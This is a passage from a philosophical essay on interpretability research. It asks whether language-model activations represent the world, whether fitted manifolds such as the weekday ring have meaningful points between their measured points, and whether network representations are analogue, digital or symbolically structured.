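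Success relevance is harder to establish because, as with the curve of years in GPT-2, a match with the text may be enough to explain a model's success. Whether the match that explains it is with the text or with the world depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still completed "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, although it would correctly predict how people usually finish the sentence.

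Williams decides what a model's task is by looking at its training. If the training only rewarded predicting the next token, the task is to produce likely text. If people then rated the model's answers and further training favoured the higher-rated ones, the model can also acquire the task of giving true answers. But raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw" too. Ratings favour truth over common belief only when the raters know the facts or check them.

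A model whose task is to produce likely text could still use a match between its vectors and the world. It might first compute a country's true capital and then adjust its answer to suit a speaker who is bad at geography. Williams therefore proposes an experiment on cases where language and the world diverge. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust the vectors to match the true capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the pattern of words instead, and see which change improved the model's performance more. They would have to measure performance on the model's own task, whether that is producing likely text or giving true answers.

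A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to showing that networks compute with these relations. They pushed the activations for city names away from each city's true coordinates, as read by a probe, and two language models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues counted true answers, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and that they didn't test whether the models were instead exploiting a match with patterns of words. Williams concludes that a text-only model could represent the world by exploiting a match with it, but that nobody has yet established that one does.

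Such evidence may be easier to find where new answers follow from old ones. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added pairs of numbers that were missing from its training data, so its success depended on a match with addition and not just with the examples it had seen. Nobody can work out that Canberra is the capital of Australia from the capitals of other countries, but we can work out new distances between cities from known ones. If a language model used its map to give correct distances that no text had stated, the match with the positions of the cities would explain its success better than a match with the words.

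## Does anything lie between the points on a fitted curve?

A point halfway between two cities on a map stands for a real place, even if nobody lives there. It is less clear what a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday stands for on a circle of weekdays. Researchers call such a circle a representation manifold, a curve or surface in activation space on which the values of one concept are thought to lie. To draw one for the weekdays, they measure only seven points and fill in the rest.

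### How to draw a ring

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded activation vectors from layer 28 of the model's 32 and kept the 64 dimensions along which the vectors varied most. They then averaged the vectors for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. They joined the seven points with a spline, a smooth curve that follows a separate formula on each stretch between neighbouring points.

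The model determines where the seven points are, but the curve between them comes from the researchers' formula. A spline would run just as smoothly through the average points for seven unrelated words, in any order.

The calendar order does come from the model. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted similar curves in three models and found that the shortest round trip through the seven points always visited the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible round trips, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the pattern of words in text, which Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months, could produce this order even if nothing lay between the days.

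Whether the weekdays form a curve depends on the concept being represented. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a representation manifold by a continuous mapping that takes each value of a concept to a different point in activation space. If the concept is time, the result is a line or a loop, but if it is only the seven names, seven separate points satisfy the definition, because any mapping from separate values is continuous. Drawing a ring through the weekdays therefore assumes that the model represents time and not only the names of days.

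### Evidence for a continuum

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) noticed that the weekdays in their plots formed clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To see whether anything could fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. They plotted these shifts but did not measure their size.

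They also replaced the weekday's position in layer 5 with points throughout a disc containing the circle, and recorded which day Mistral then gave the highest probability as the answer. That day depended mainly on the point's angle. But recording only the most likely day divides the disc into seven slices whether the network represents a continuum or seven separate states.

Wurgaft and colleagues recorded all the probabilities Llama assigned to possible answers. When Llama's answer is Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday, according to *manifold steering*, Goodfire's account of the same work. The researchers averaged the probabilities for each answer and fitted a second curve, the output curve, through these averages, using the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates. Distances between days along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances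 along the output curve, while straight-line distances between the activation points correlated at 0.89.

The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the model represented the seven days as arbitrary labels, with every point equally far from every other. Measured along a curve drawn through the points in calendar order, Tuesday would still be one step from Monday, Wednesday two and Thursday three. A second curve with evenly spaced days in the same order would give the same distances, so the correlation would be perfect. The 0.89 is better evidence that the activations follow the calendar, because straight-line distances don't depend on the fitted curve. Neither figure is evidence about the stretches between days because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the comparison used only the seven averages.

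Steering tests the stretches between the points. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced Llama's activation with each of 50 points along the ring between two days' averages. On the path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they used a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and near the middle of some lines, unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

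Part of this result follows from how the researchers drew the ring. It passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the straight line doesn't, so seven separate states would also produce an orderly sequence on the ring and a jump on the line. The researchers also chose a gradual sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The path they found was closer to the ring than a straight line was (an R² of 0.77, against 0.42), but the chosen outputs also passed through the intermediate days. The smooth change between one day and the next is better evidence for a continuum, because the seven averages alone don't guarantee it.

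### Steps instead of a slope

Gupta and colleagues argue that the change was smooth because Wurgaft and colleagues steered so close to the output. In the last few layers, changing the activation affects the score for each word fairly directly. Suppose the vector for Monday gives "Monday" a score 5 higher than "Tuesday", the vector for Tuesday does the reverse, and the scores change steadily in between. If we ignore other words, the probability of "Tuesday" is 0.7 per cent at the start, 8 per cent a quarter of the way along, 50 per cent halfway and 92 per cent after three quarters. The same would happen between the vectors for two unrelated words, so a smooth change this late in the network doesn't require a meaningful halfway point.

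They therefore steered the layer 2 activation at the word for the day, in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved the activation round the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The same stepwise pattern appeared with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions. However, the early and late experiments differed in text position as well as layer. The early one altered the day named in the question, while the late one altered the activation from which the model produces its answer.

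To measure sensitivity more generally, Gupta and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in layer 2 would alter the activations in layer 28. Earlier work had found that the activations a network normally produces often lie in regions where small changes have little effect, with more sensitive regions between them. The weekdays fitted this pattern, and their seven regions of low sensitivity stretched out from the centre like spokes.

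The effect depended strongly on the direction of movement. In Llama, the later activations were 3.71 times as sensitive to movement along the ring at points between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. When the researchers combined all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for seven states therefore comes mostly from movement along the ring, and there is little of it in GPT-2 XL.

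The names of the days account for some of the pattern, since a network choosing between seven words might respond in steps for that reason alone. When Gupta and colleagues removed the scores for all 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a space before it), the changes in the output became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that the high sensitivity between days could be specific to the curve they fitted. Another route from Monday to Tuesday might pass through less sensitive regions.

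Even a clear step in the output wouldn't prove that the representation in layer 2 is discrete. If we connect a liquid thermometer to a display that shows only whole degrees, the display changes in steps while the column moves smoothly. To rule out a similar effect in the network, researchers need to know whether any ordinary text puts the activation between two days and, if so, how the network uses that intermediate value.

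### Looking for Monday night

Time of day is an obvious candidate for what lies between the days on the ring. If the ring represented time evenly, each day would take up about 51 degrees and each hour about 2.1. With noon at a day's average point, 1 am and 11 pm would be about 24 degrees to either side. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined clock times with days. They found that the days shifted in the directions that Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, or about three hours. The averages for neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days by similar amounts.

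The researchers then tested whether moving along the ring affects the times that Llama predicts. They used unfinished sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour from the probabilities of the next words. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along a different direction, from early times to late ones, made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse made it 1.8 hours earlier. Llama therefore represents time of day, but in a direction almost unrelated to the ring. This result is stronger evidence against a continuum of time than the sensitivity map, because it doesn't depend on what counts as a natural activation.

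Points between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. If the network blended two days equally, the activation should lie midway between their points. On an evenly spaced ring, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday is in the direction of Tuesday and 62 per cent as far from the centre as the days are. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre but stayed near the direction of one of the two days, which looks like a weaker version of one day rather than a blend of two.

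The result is clear for days two or three apart. The two clusters for neighbouring days were too close for the researchers to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative about the stretches that the spline fills in.

Finally, they examined nearly 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, and many fell between the averages. But when the researchers ended the same excerpt with each of the seven days, the seven points tended to shift together without rotating around the ring. After they subtracted this shared shift, the points formed seven tight clusters. The network receives only one version of an excerpt, though, so this test assumes that its later layers can discount the shared shift without the other six.

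### Discrete but not thereby digital

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the ring consists of seven states in a circular order. It would then be discrete, like the ticking clock hand, but not digital in Lewis's sense, because it doesn't combine several stepped magnitudes. It could be an analogue representation with a resolution of one day, or a set of seven labels ordered only by how people use the words.

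To decide between these, we need to know whether the model uses the order. Llama seems to make little use of it for questions about how many days after Monday something happens, since Feucht and colleagues found that it answers them by adding ordinary numbers. The extra probability that Llama gives to neighbouring days might be a benefit of the order, because a small disturbance would then lead to a nearby day rather than a random one. But off-by-one errors in the addition would produce the same pattern.

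A test of colour terms shows how researchers could investigate this without examining the network's internal workings. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model read examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, such as the code for orange with "orange". All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. In a second version, the experimenters "rotated" the codes, which changed every pairing but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. The right name was among the model's top three answers 36 per cent of the time in both versions, and 13 per cent of the time when the experimenters shuffled the pairings at random.

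The model therefore used relations between colours and did not just recall which code belongs to which name. A similar experiment could tell a model that each weekday name now refers to the day two days later, or reassign the names at random. If the model handled the shift much better than the random assignment, it would be using the order of the days, although the experiment wouldn't show whether that order was the one on the ring.

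### Concepts with a value at every point

Weekdays are a hard case for anyone who expects a continuum, because English has no name for a day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Hue would be a fairer test, because there is a shade between any two shades of green.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues form a continuous closed curve in models that process both pictures and text. The shades that people call green are bunched tightly together on this curve, so categories in language can distort a continuum without breaking it into separate points. Bhalla and colleagues also steered Llama along hue, using the average points for between five and ten ranges of colour codes. Because the codes covered a range of hues, the points between two averages correspond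 to colours that can occur in text, unlike the points between two weekdays. But they steered in layer 19, so we don't know whether steps would appear if they steered in layer 2.

In the network that predicts pictures of a car in a valley, the car's position is also continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along its activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations and the average point for each position. The car's smooth movement in the predicted pictures is more convincing evidence.

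Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call this the model's belief about the source of the numbers. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations formed a smooth, bent curve. The mean of a list isn't the value of any particular token, so the points on this curve can't simply be labels for words in the input.

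These lists also make it possible to distinguish an intermediate value from a mixture. At the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, a model that has to name a day can only divide its probability between the two. Halfway between means of 300 and 700, a model predicting numbers could predict numbers around 500, or numbers around 300 half the time and around 700 the other half. Both predictions have a mean of 500, but the standard deviation is 100 for the first and √(100² + 200²), or about 224, for the second.

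When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700, the predictions reached a mean of 500, but their spread was much too large. When they steered along the curve, the spread stayed close to 100. But the curve was fitted to means in steps of 50, including 500, so its success at 500 doesn't show that the stretches between measured points are meaningful.

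Their probes provide a better check. They trained a probe direction to read each mean from the activations, and found that they could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining. This probably would not work for an ordinary set of categories, such as cats, dogs and horses. But the result is about the probe directions, which they point out can have a different geometry from the activations themselves.

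The model also left the curve when its evidence changed. The researchers gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The model's predictions moved quickly to the new mean, but their spread increased on the way and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model didn't pass through a series of equally narrow bell curves around 400, 500 and 600, although it can represent all of them.

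*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that language models treat a point between the input vectors for two words as having a meaning distinct from that of either word, even though such points never occur in ordinary text. A meaningful response to one of these points therefore doesn't establish that the network uses them when processing ordinary text.

A newer test, *MAxBench* (2026), samples points along a spline and checks whether the outputs they make the model produce are all valid examples of the concept and together cover all its values. This could show that a curve runs through meaningless regions. But a point between Monday and Tuesday would pass if it made the model write "Monday", so the test can't distinguish a curve that represents seven separate days from one that represents a continuum.

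A more informative test would leave out part of a continuous range. Researchers could fit the curve without using any bell curves with means between 450 and 550, steer an early layer to the middle of the gap, and see whether the model predicts a narrow range of numbers around 500. They could then give it lists with a mean of 500 and check whether the activations fall in the same place. If both tests succeeded, the curve would have predicted a state that the network uses.

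## Can a network be digital at one level and analogue at another?

Every point on these curves, including those between two weekdays, is a list of numbers in a computer's memory. The computer stores each number as a string of bits, or binary digits, so one could object that an activation can't be analogue because nothing in the machine grows as the number grows. In one common 16-bit code, for example, 1 is 0011110000000000 and 2 is 0100000000000000. If a chip uses a high voltage for each 1 in the string, going from 1 to 2 reduces the number of high voltages from four to one.

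Reading each string as an ordinary binary numeral puts the strings in an order that matches the numbers. But the resulting quantity is like V, the weighted sum of voltages that Lewis did not count as analogue.

The objection is consistent with Maley's view that analogue representation depends on physical magnitudes. A digital program can run on any hardware with two distinguishable states, so an engineer can describe the program without mentioning voltages. Maley thinks this is impossible for an analogue computer. To keep a running total of a changing quantity, an electronic machine might use a feedback circuit, and a mechanical one might use a small wheel turning on a rotating disc. The two machines perform the same mathematical operation but have no procedure in common. A description that covers both by leaving out the voltages and rotations includes only the numbers being represented,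 not the physical magnitudes that represent them.

### Five minus three

Suppose a network records the temperatures of two rooms as 5 and 3, in the same coordinate of two vectors, and later subtracts one from the other to find the warmer room. A digital chip that uses four bits for each number holds 0101 and 0011. It subtracts place by place, borrowing from the fours place to subtract in the twos place, and gets 0010, or 2. An analogue circuit could hold 5 volts and 3 volts and output 2 volts.

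On Maley's account, only the second machine represents the temperatures in analogue form. If engineers moved a trained network from a digital chip to an analogue one, its format would change even if it still gave the same answers.

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo locate format in computation instead. In their view, a format consists of the values that each vehicle can take and the limits that vehicles place on each other's values. They compare this to classifying toy figures by which limbs move, how far they move, and whether moving one leg also moves the other, regardless of what the toys are made of. A difference counts only if later steps in the computation respond to it, so a chip's voltages have two relevant values even though they vary continuously.

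We can take the coordinates in the subtraction as the vehicles. Each has many possible values, and the result must equal the difference between the first two. This description is true of both machines, apart from small errors. If we instead take the chip's memory cells as the vehicles, each has only two values, and the rules for borrowing set the limits. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo might not call either description "analogue" or "digital", since they doubt that categories based on maps and sentences suit cognitive systems.

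Lee and colleagues identify a format by the rule that maps vehicles to contents, so they also need to choose a vehicle. If the vehicle is the number in the coordinate, the rule is "higher means warmer" and the representation is analogue. If the vehicle is the string of bits, its order matches the order of the temperatures only when somebody ranks the strings as numerals. Whether that ranking counts depends on which relations are natural, which Lee and colleagues leave open.

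In *Analog representations and their users* (Katz, 2016), Matthew Katz argues that a scheme of representation is analogue or digital only relative to a user, and that which it is depends on facts about that user. This approach suits the example because a network's operations add coordinates, multiply them and apply curved functions to them, but never act on individual bits, whereas the chip's arithmetic circuits work only on bits. The same strings of bits could therefore serve as magnitudes for the network and as digits for the circuits.

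Whether a network can be digital at one level and analogue at another therefore depends on which account we accept. On Maley's account, a network on a digital chip is digital throughout, however smoothly its coordinates vary. The other accounts allow both descriptions, and distinguishing the two levels helps explain the network's mistakes. As in Beck's argument about noise, a flipped bit can turn 5 into 13, while slightly disturbing the coordinate only changes it to 4.9 or 5.1. Flipped bits are rare, so we can learn much more about a network's coordinates than about its bits from its everyday mistakes.

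### Who loves whom in four numbers

Symbols can also reappear at a higher level. The wheels that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 use nearly continuous coordinates to represent decimal digits, much as a chip uses continuous voltages to represent bits. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, points out that the curved functions in networks make this possible. One such function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.0002 as *x* goes from 8 to 9. The function passes on a graded quantity near zero and acts almost like a switch far from it.

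Switches don't explain how a network combines symbols. Adding the vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" gives the same sum whoever loves whom. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation, which has a vector for each item, or filler, and a vector for each role. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector binds the two and produces a table of numbers. The sum of these tables represents the whole sentence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used this method to analyse trained networks in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

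Let Mary be (1, 2) and John (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). For "Mary loves John", the tables are:

- Mary as lover: top row 1, 1; bottom row 2, 2;
- John as loved: top row 3, −3; bottom row 1, −1;
- their sum: top row 4, −2; bottom row 3, 1.

For "John loves Mary", the sum has a top row of 4, 2 and a bottom row of 3, −1. The first column is the same for both sentences because it is the sum of the two names' vectors. The second column is the lover's vector minus the loved one's, so its signs change when the two names swap places.

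To find out who has a role, we take the dot product of each row with the role's vector and halve the results. In "Mary loves John", the lover is

((4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2, (3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2) = (1, 2),

which is Mary. The loved one is

((4 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2, (3 × 1 − 1 × 1)/2) = (3, 1),

which is John. The same steps applied to the other table give John as the lover and Mary as the loved one. We halve the results because each role vector has a squared length of 2. This simple method works because the roles are at right angles. Other roles need different reading vectors, and reading is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. A third role, for the verb, would therefore need a third dimension.

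### Fitting the formula to trained networks

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn something similar without being designed to. In their first example, one part of a network turned a list of up to six letters into a single vector, and a second part used the vector to write the list backwards. They chose a set of possible roles, such as "first" and "second". They then adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear transformation until the tensor product formula's vector for each list was as close as possible to the network's own. They gave the formula's vectors to the second part of the network and counted how often it still reversed the whole list correctly.

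They did this with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, average accuracy was above 99 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. A formula that gave every letter the same role did badly, except when the networks had learned to put letters into alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant. The 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than the 21 based on position, so having more roles to adjust didn't guarantee success.

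The researchers then studied seven language models. They trained a separate network to recover the words of a list or sentence from the vector at the full stop after it. When the formula used roles for subject, verb and object, this network recovered every simple sentence from the formula's vectors. But the network is not part of the language model, which may not use the vector in the same way.

A stronger test used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. In every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the varying parts of each prompt with vectors from the formula. The roles suited the task, for example "second letter in the list named x". The model then did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest gap, in arithmetic, was about 2.4 percentage points.

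Replacing a vector with a close copy, such as the helix that approximated GPT-J's numbers, should leave the answer unchanged however the network uses the vector. Changing one part of the proposed structure is a better test of whether the network uses that structure. In −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's contribution for 3 in its role and added the contribution for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. The researchers could also move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", so that the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Changing the vectors at a word was usually enough to replace it, but moving a word to another role worked much less well unless they also changed the vectors at later words.

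GPT-OSS might still have an arbitrary label for each pairing, such as one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". To test this, the researchers left some pairings out when they fitted the formula, such as the letter C in third place. If the labels were arbitrary, the formula could place the letters from missing pairings no better than chance, which with three such letters means being right one time in six. It usually did much better, though not for one type of letter network or for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

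This is good evidence that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically. However, it does not show that networks can handle new combinations, because the researchers left the pairings out of the formula's training but not out of the networks' training. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

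### Approximate symbols

The fit doesn't identify a single scheme. A formula that counts positions from both ends can imitate one that counts only from the left, and several other proposals for binding vectors are special cases of the formula. McCoy and colleagues say their claim is about the general structure of fillers and roles. They don't claim that networks calculate tensor products, and they leave for future work how networks produce this structure and how later layers read it.

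The separate network had learned to read the real vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, yet it did better on the formula's approximations. For complex sentences, it recovered 96 per cent from the approximations and 71 per cent from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure blurred by noise, and that the formula removes the noise. They may be right, but the formula builds its vector from the words of the sentence, so it may be restoring words that the model's vector had lost as well as sharpening those that were still there. The researchers also think that departures from exact symbols might be useful, for example in combining rules of grammar with statistical knowledge.

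Representations can also be language-like without being digital. To be language-like, they need parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences, which can combine into longer sentences. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) argues that the evidence supports this kind of structure in some of the human brain's representations, but not a digital code like a computer's.

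A tensor product could combine digital roles with analogue fillers. If the fillers are digits and the roles are places, the result is an ordinary numeral, which is digital. But if the role is "temperature of the kitchen", the filler could move smoothly along a line as the kitchen warms, while the roles remained distinct symbols. McCoy and colleagues note that the formula allows blends of this kind, although they tested it only with discrete fillers and roles. Their results are therefore evidence of combinable parts, which need not be digital.

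### Who loves pie?

A language model also has to keep track of pairings that first appear in a prompt, such as "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie". It might give each pair a tag and answer a question about Ann by finding the food with her tag. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to test this. The researchers average the vectors at the queried name over many prompts, separately for questions about the first pair and the second. In a new prompt, they subtract one average and add the other, to see whether the model gives the other pair's answer. The averaged prompts use different names, so a switch in the answer could not depend on the particular names in the new prompt, but it could still depend on position, since one tag always goes with the first pair and the other with the second.

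Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed an experiment that separates position from other clues. In their example, a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers moved the activation vector from the end of the second prompt into the model's run on the first. The model should then answer:

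- "jam" if the vector carries a position, because Ann came second in the other prompt;
- "ale" if it carries Ann's name, because Ann loves ale in the first prompt;
- "pie" if it points directly to the answer from the other prompt.

All three effects appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In lists of 20 pairs, position decided the answer at the beginning and the end, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from pairs close to the correct position. The name and the direct pointer each favoured a single item, whereas position favoured an item and its neighbours. A model that combined the three signals predicted the language models' next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

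The same activation vector can therefore carry both a blurred position and sharp, symbol-like pointers. The blur resembles the errors people make when they estimate a number of dots, but it doesn't follow Weber's law. If the noise grew in proportion to the position, the last pair would be the hardest to find, but it was among the easiest. A model that counted from both ends, like the formula that best fitted the letter networks, would have the most difficulty with the middle pairs, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that models count this way.

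Pairings can also change, as when somebody moves a key from one box to another. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced these updates to a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma, the pairing shows up clearly in both the "query" and "key" vectors, whose dot products determine where a head attends, while in Llama it shows up mainly in the key vectors. Models can therefore do the same symbolic task with differently organised vectors.

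### Grammar and word meaning

Boleda argues that language mixes the discrete and the graded, and that language models have learned to do the same. Grammar often requires a choice between two options, such as "is" and "are" in "A student is crossing the street". No such rule determines whether to write "fast" or "swift". Even grammar has unclear cases, since people accept both "is" and "are" after "a group of students".

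Boleda counts a network's behaviour as near-discrete if a small part of the network handles one piece of linguistic information in a way that people can interpret. In one example, changing a single neuron in a translation system turned the French for "supported" from the past tense into the present. In another, an attention head in BERT linked "its" to "plant" across the five tokens between them. A group of heads in GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one.

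These examples show that some grammatical processing is local and that parts of it follow simple procedures. They are weaker evidence that it is discrete. A thermometer's column is also a small part that carries one piece of information, but it varies smoothly. The translation system had to choose a past or a present verb, so its output would have switched even if the neuron represented tense by degrees. The repeated-name procedure is better evidence because it selects and copies items rather than adjusting an amount. For word meaning, Boleda relies mostly on the widely accepted view that vectors represent it in a graded way, so the contrast between grammar and meaning is plausible but doesn't come from a direct comparison.

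### Lists and trees

In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) doubts that transformers have the right format for human language. He distinguishes formats by how much structure they guarantee. A set has no order (sublinear), a list has a single order (linear), and a graph or tree can have branches (supralinear). "Linear" here means list-like and is unrelated to the "linear" in "linear probe". Klein argues that human language needs a supralinear format and that transformers support a linear one at best.

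Klein's argument concerns what stays the same when a transformer processes its vectors, whatever it has learned. Klein accepts that transformers must carry information about the structure of language, but denies that this determines the format of their representations. A photograph of a family tree contains all the relationships, but nobody can add a cousin to it and have software update the other relatives' entries. Klein defines a format by such operations and by what they are guaranteed to preserve. The trees that Hewitt and Manning recovered from BERT would therefore not be enough to establish its format, since a probe can extract a tree that the network cannot use as one.

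McCoy and colleagues' results support both sides. Roles based on word order fitted the models' vectors at the full stops after complex sentences better than roles based on grammar did, as Klein might expect. But task-specific roles fitted GPT-OSS's vectors better than positions did on its six tasks. When the researchers edited those vectors during two grammar tasks, edits that followed sentence structure usually worked, while those that followed only word order usually failed.

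Klein could reply that GPT-OSS needs only a list with a label on each word, such as "adjective describing the object", because the test sentences had a limited range of structures. This reply is reasonable, but making it means accepting that the model uses more than word order. Klein also allows that programs can build complex formats out of simpler ones, so a list with enough labels and the right operations could function as a tree. His argument covers only simple transformers, and he has described the paper as a draft he is not entirely happy with, though he still stands by its general line. Even if he is right, a transformer could still represent numbers digitally, because a numeral needs only a list of digits in a fixed order.
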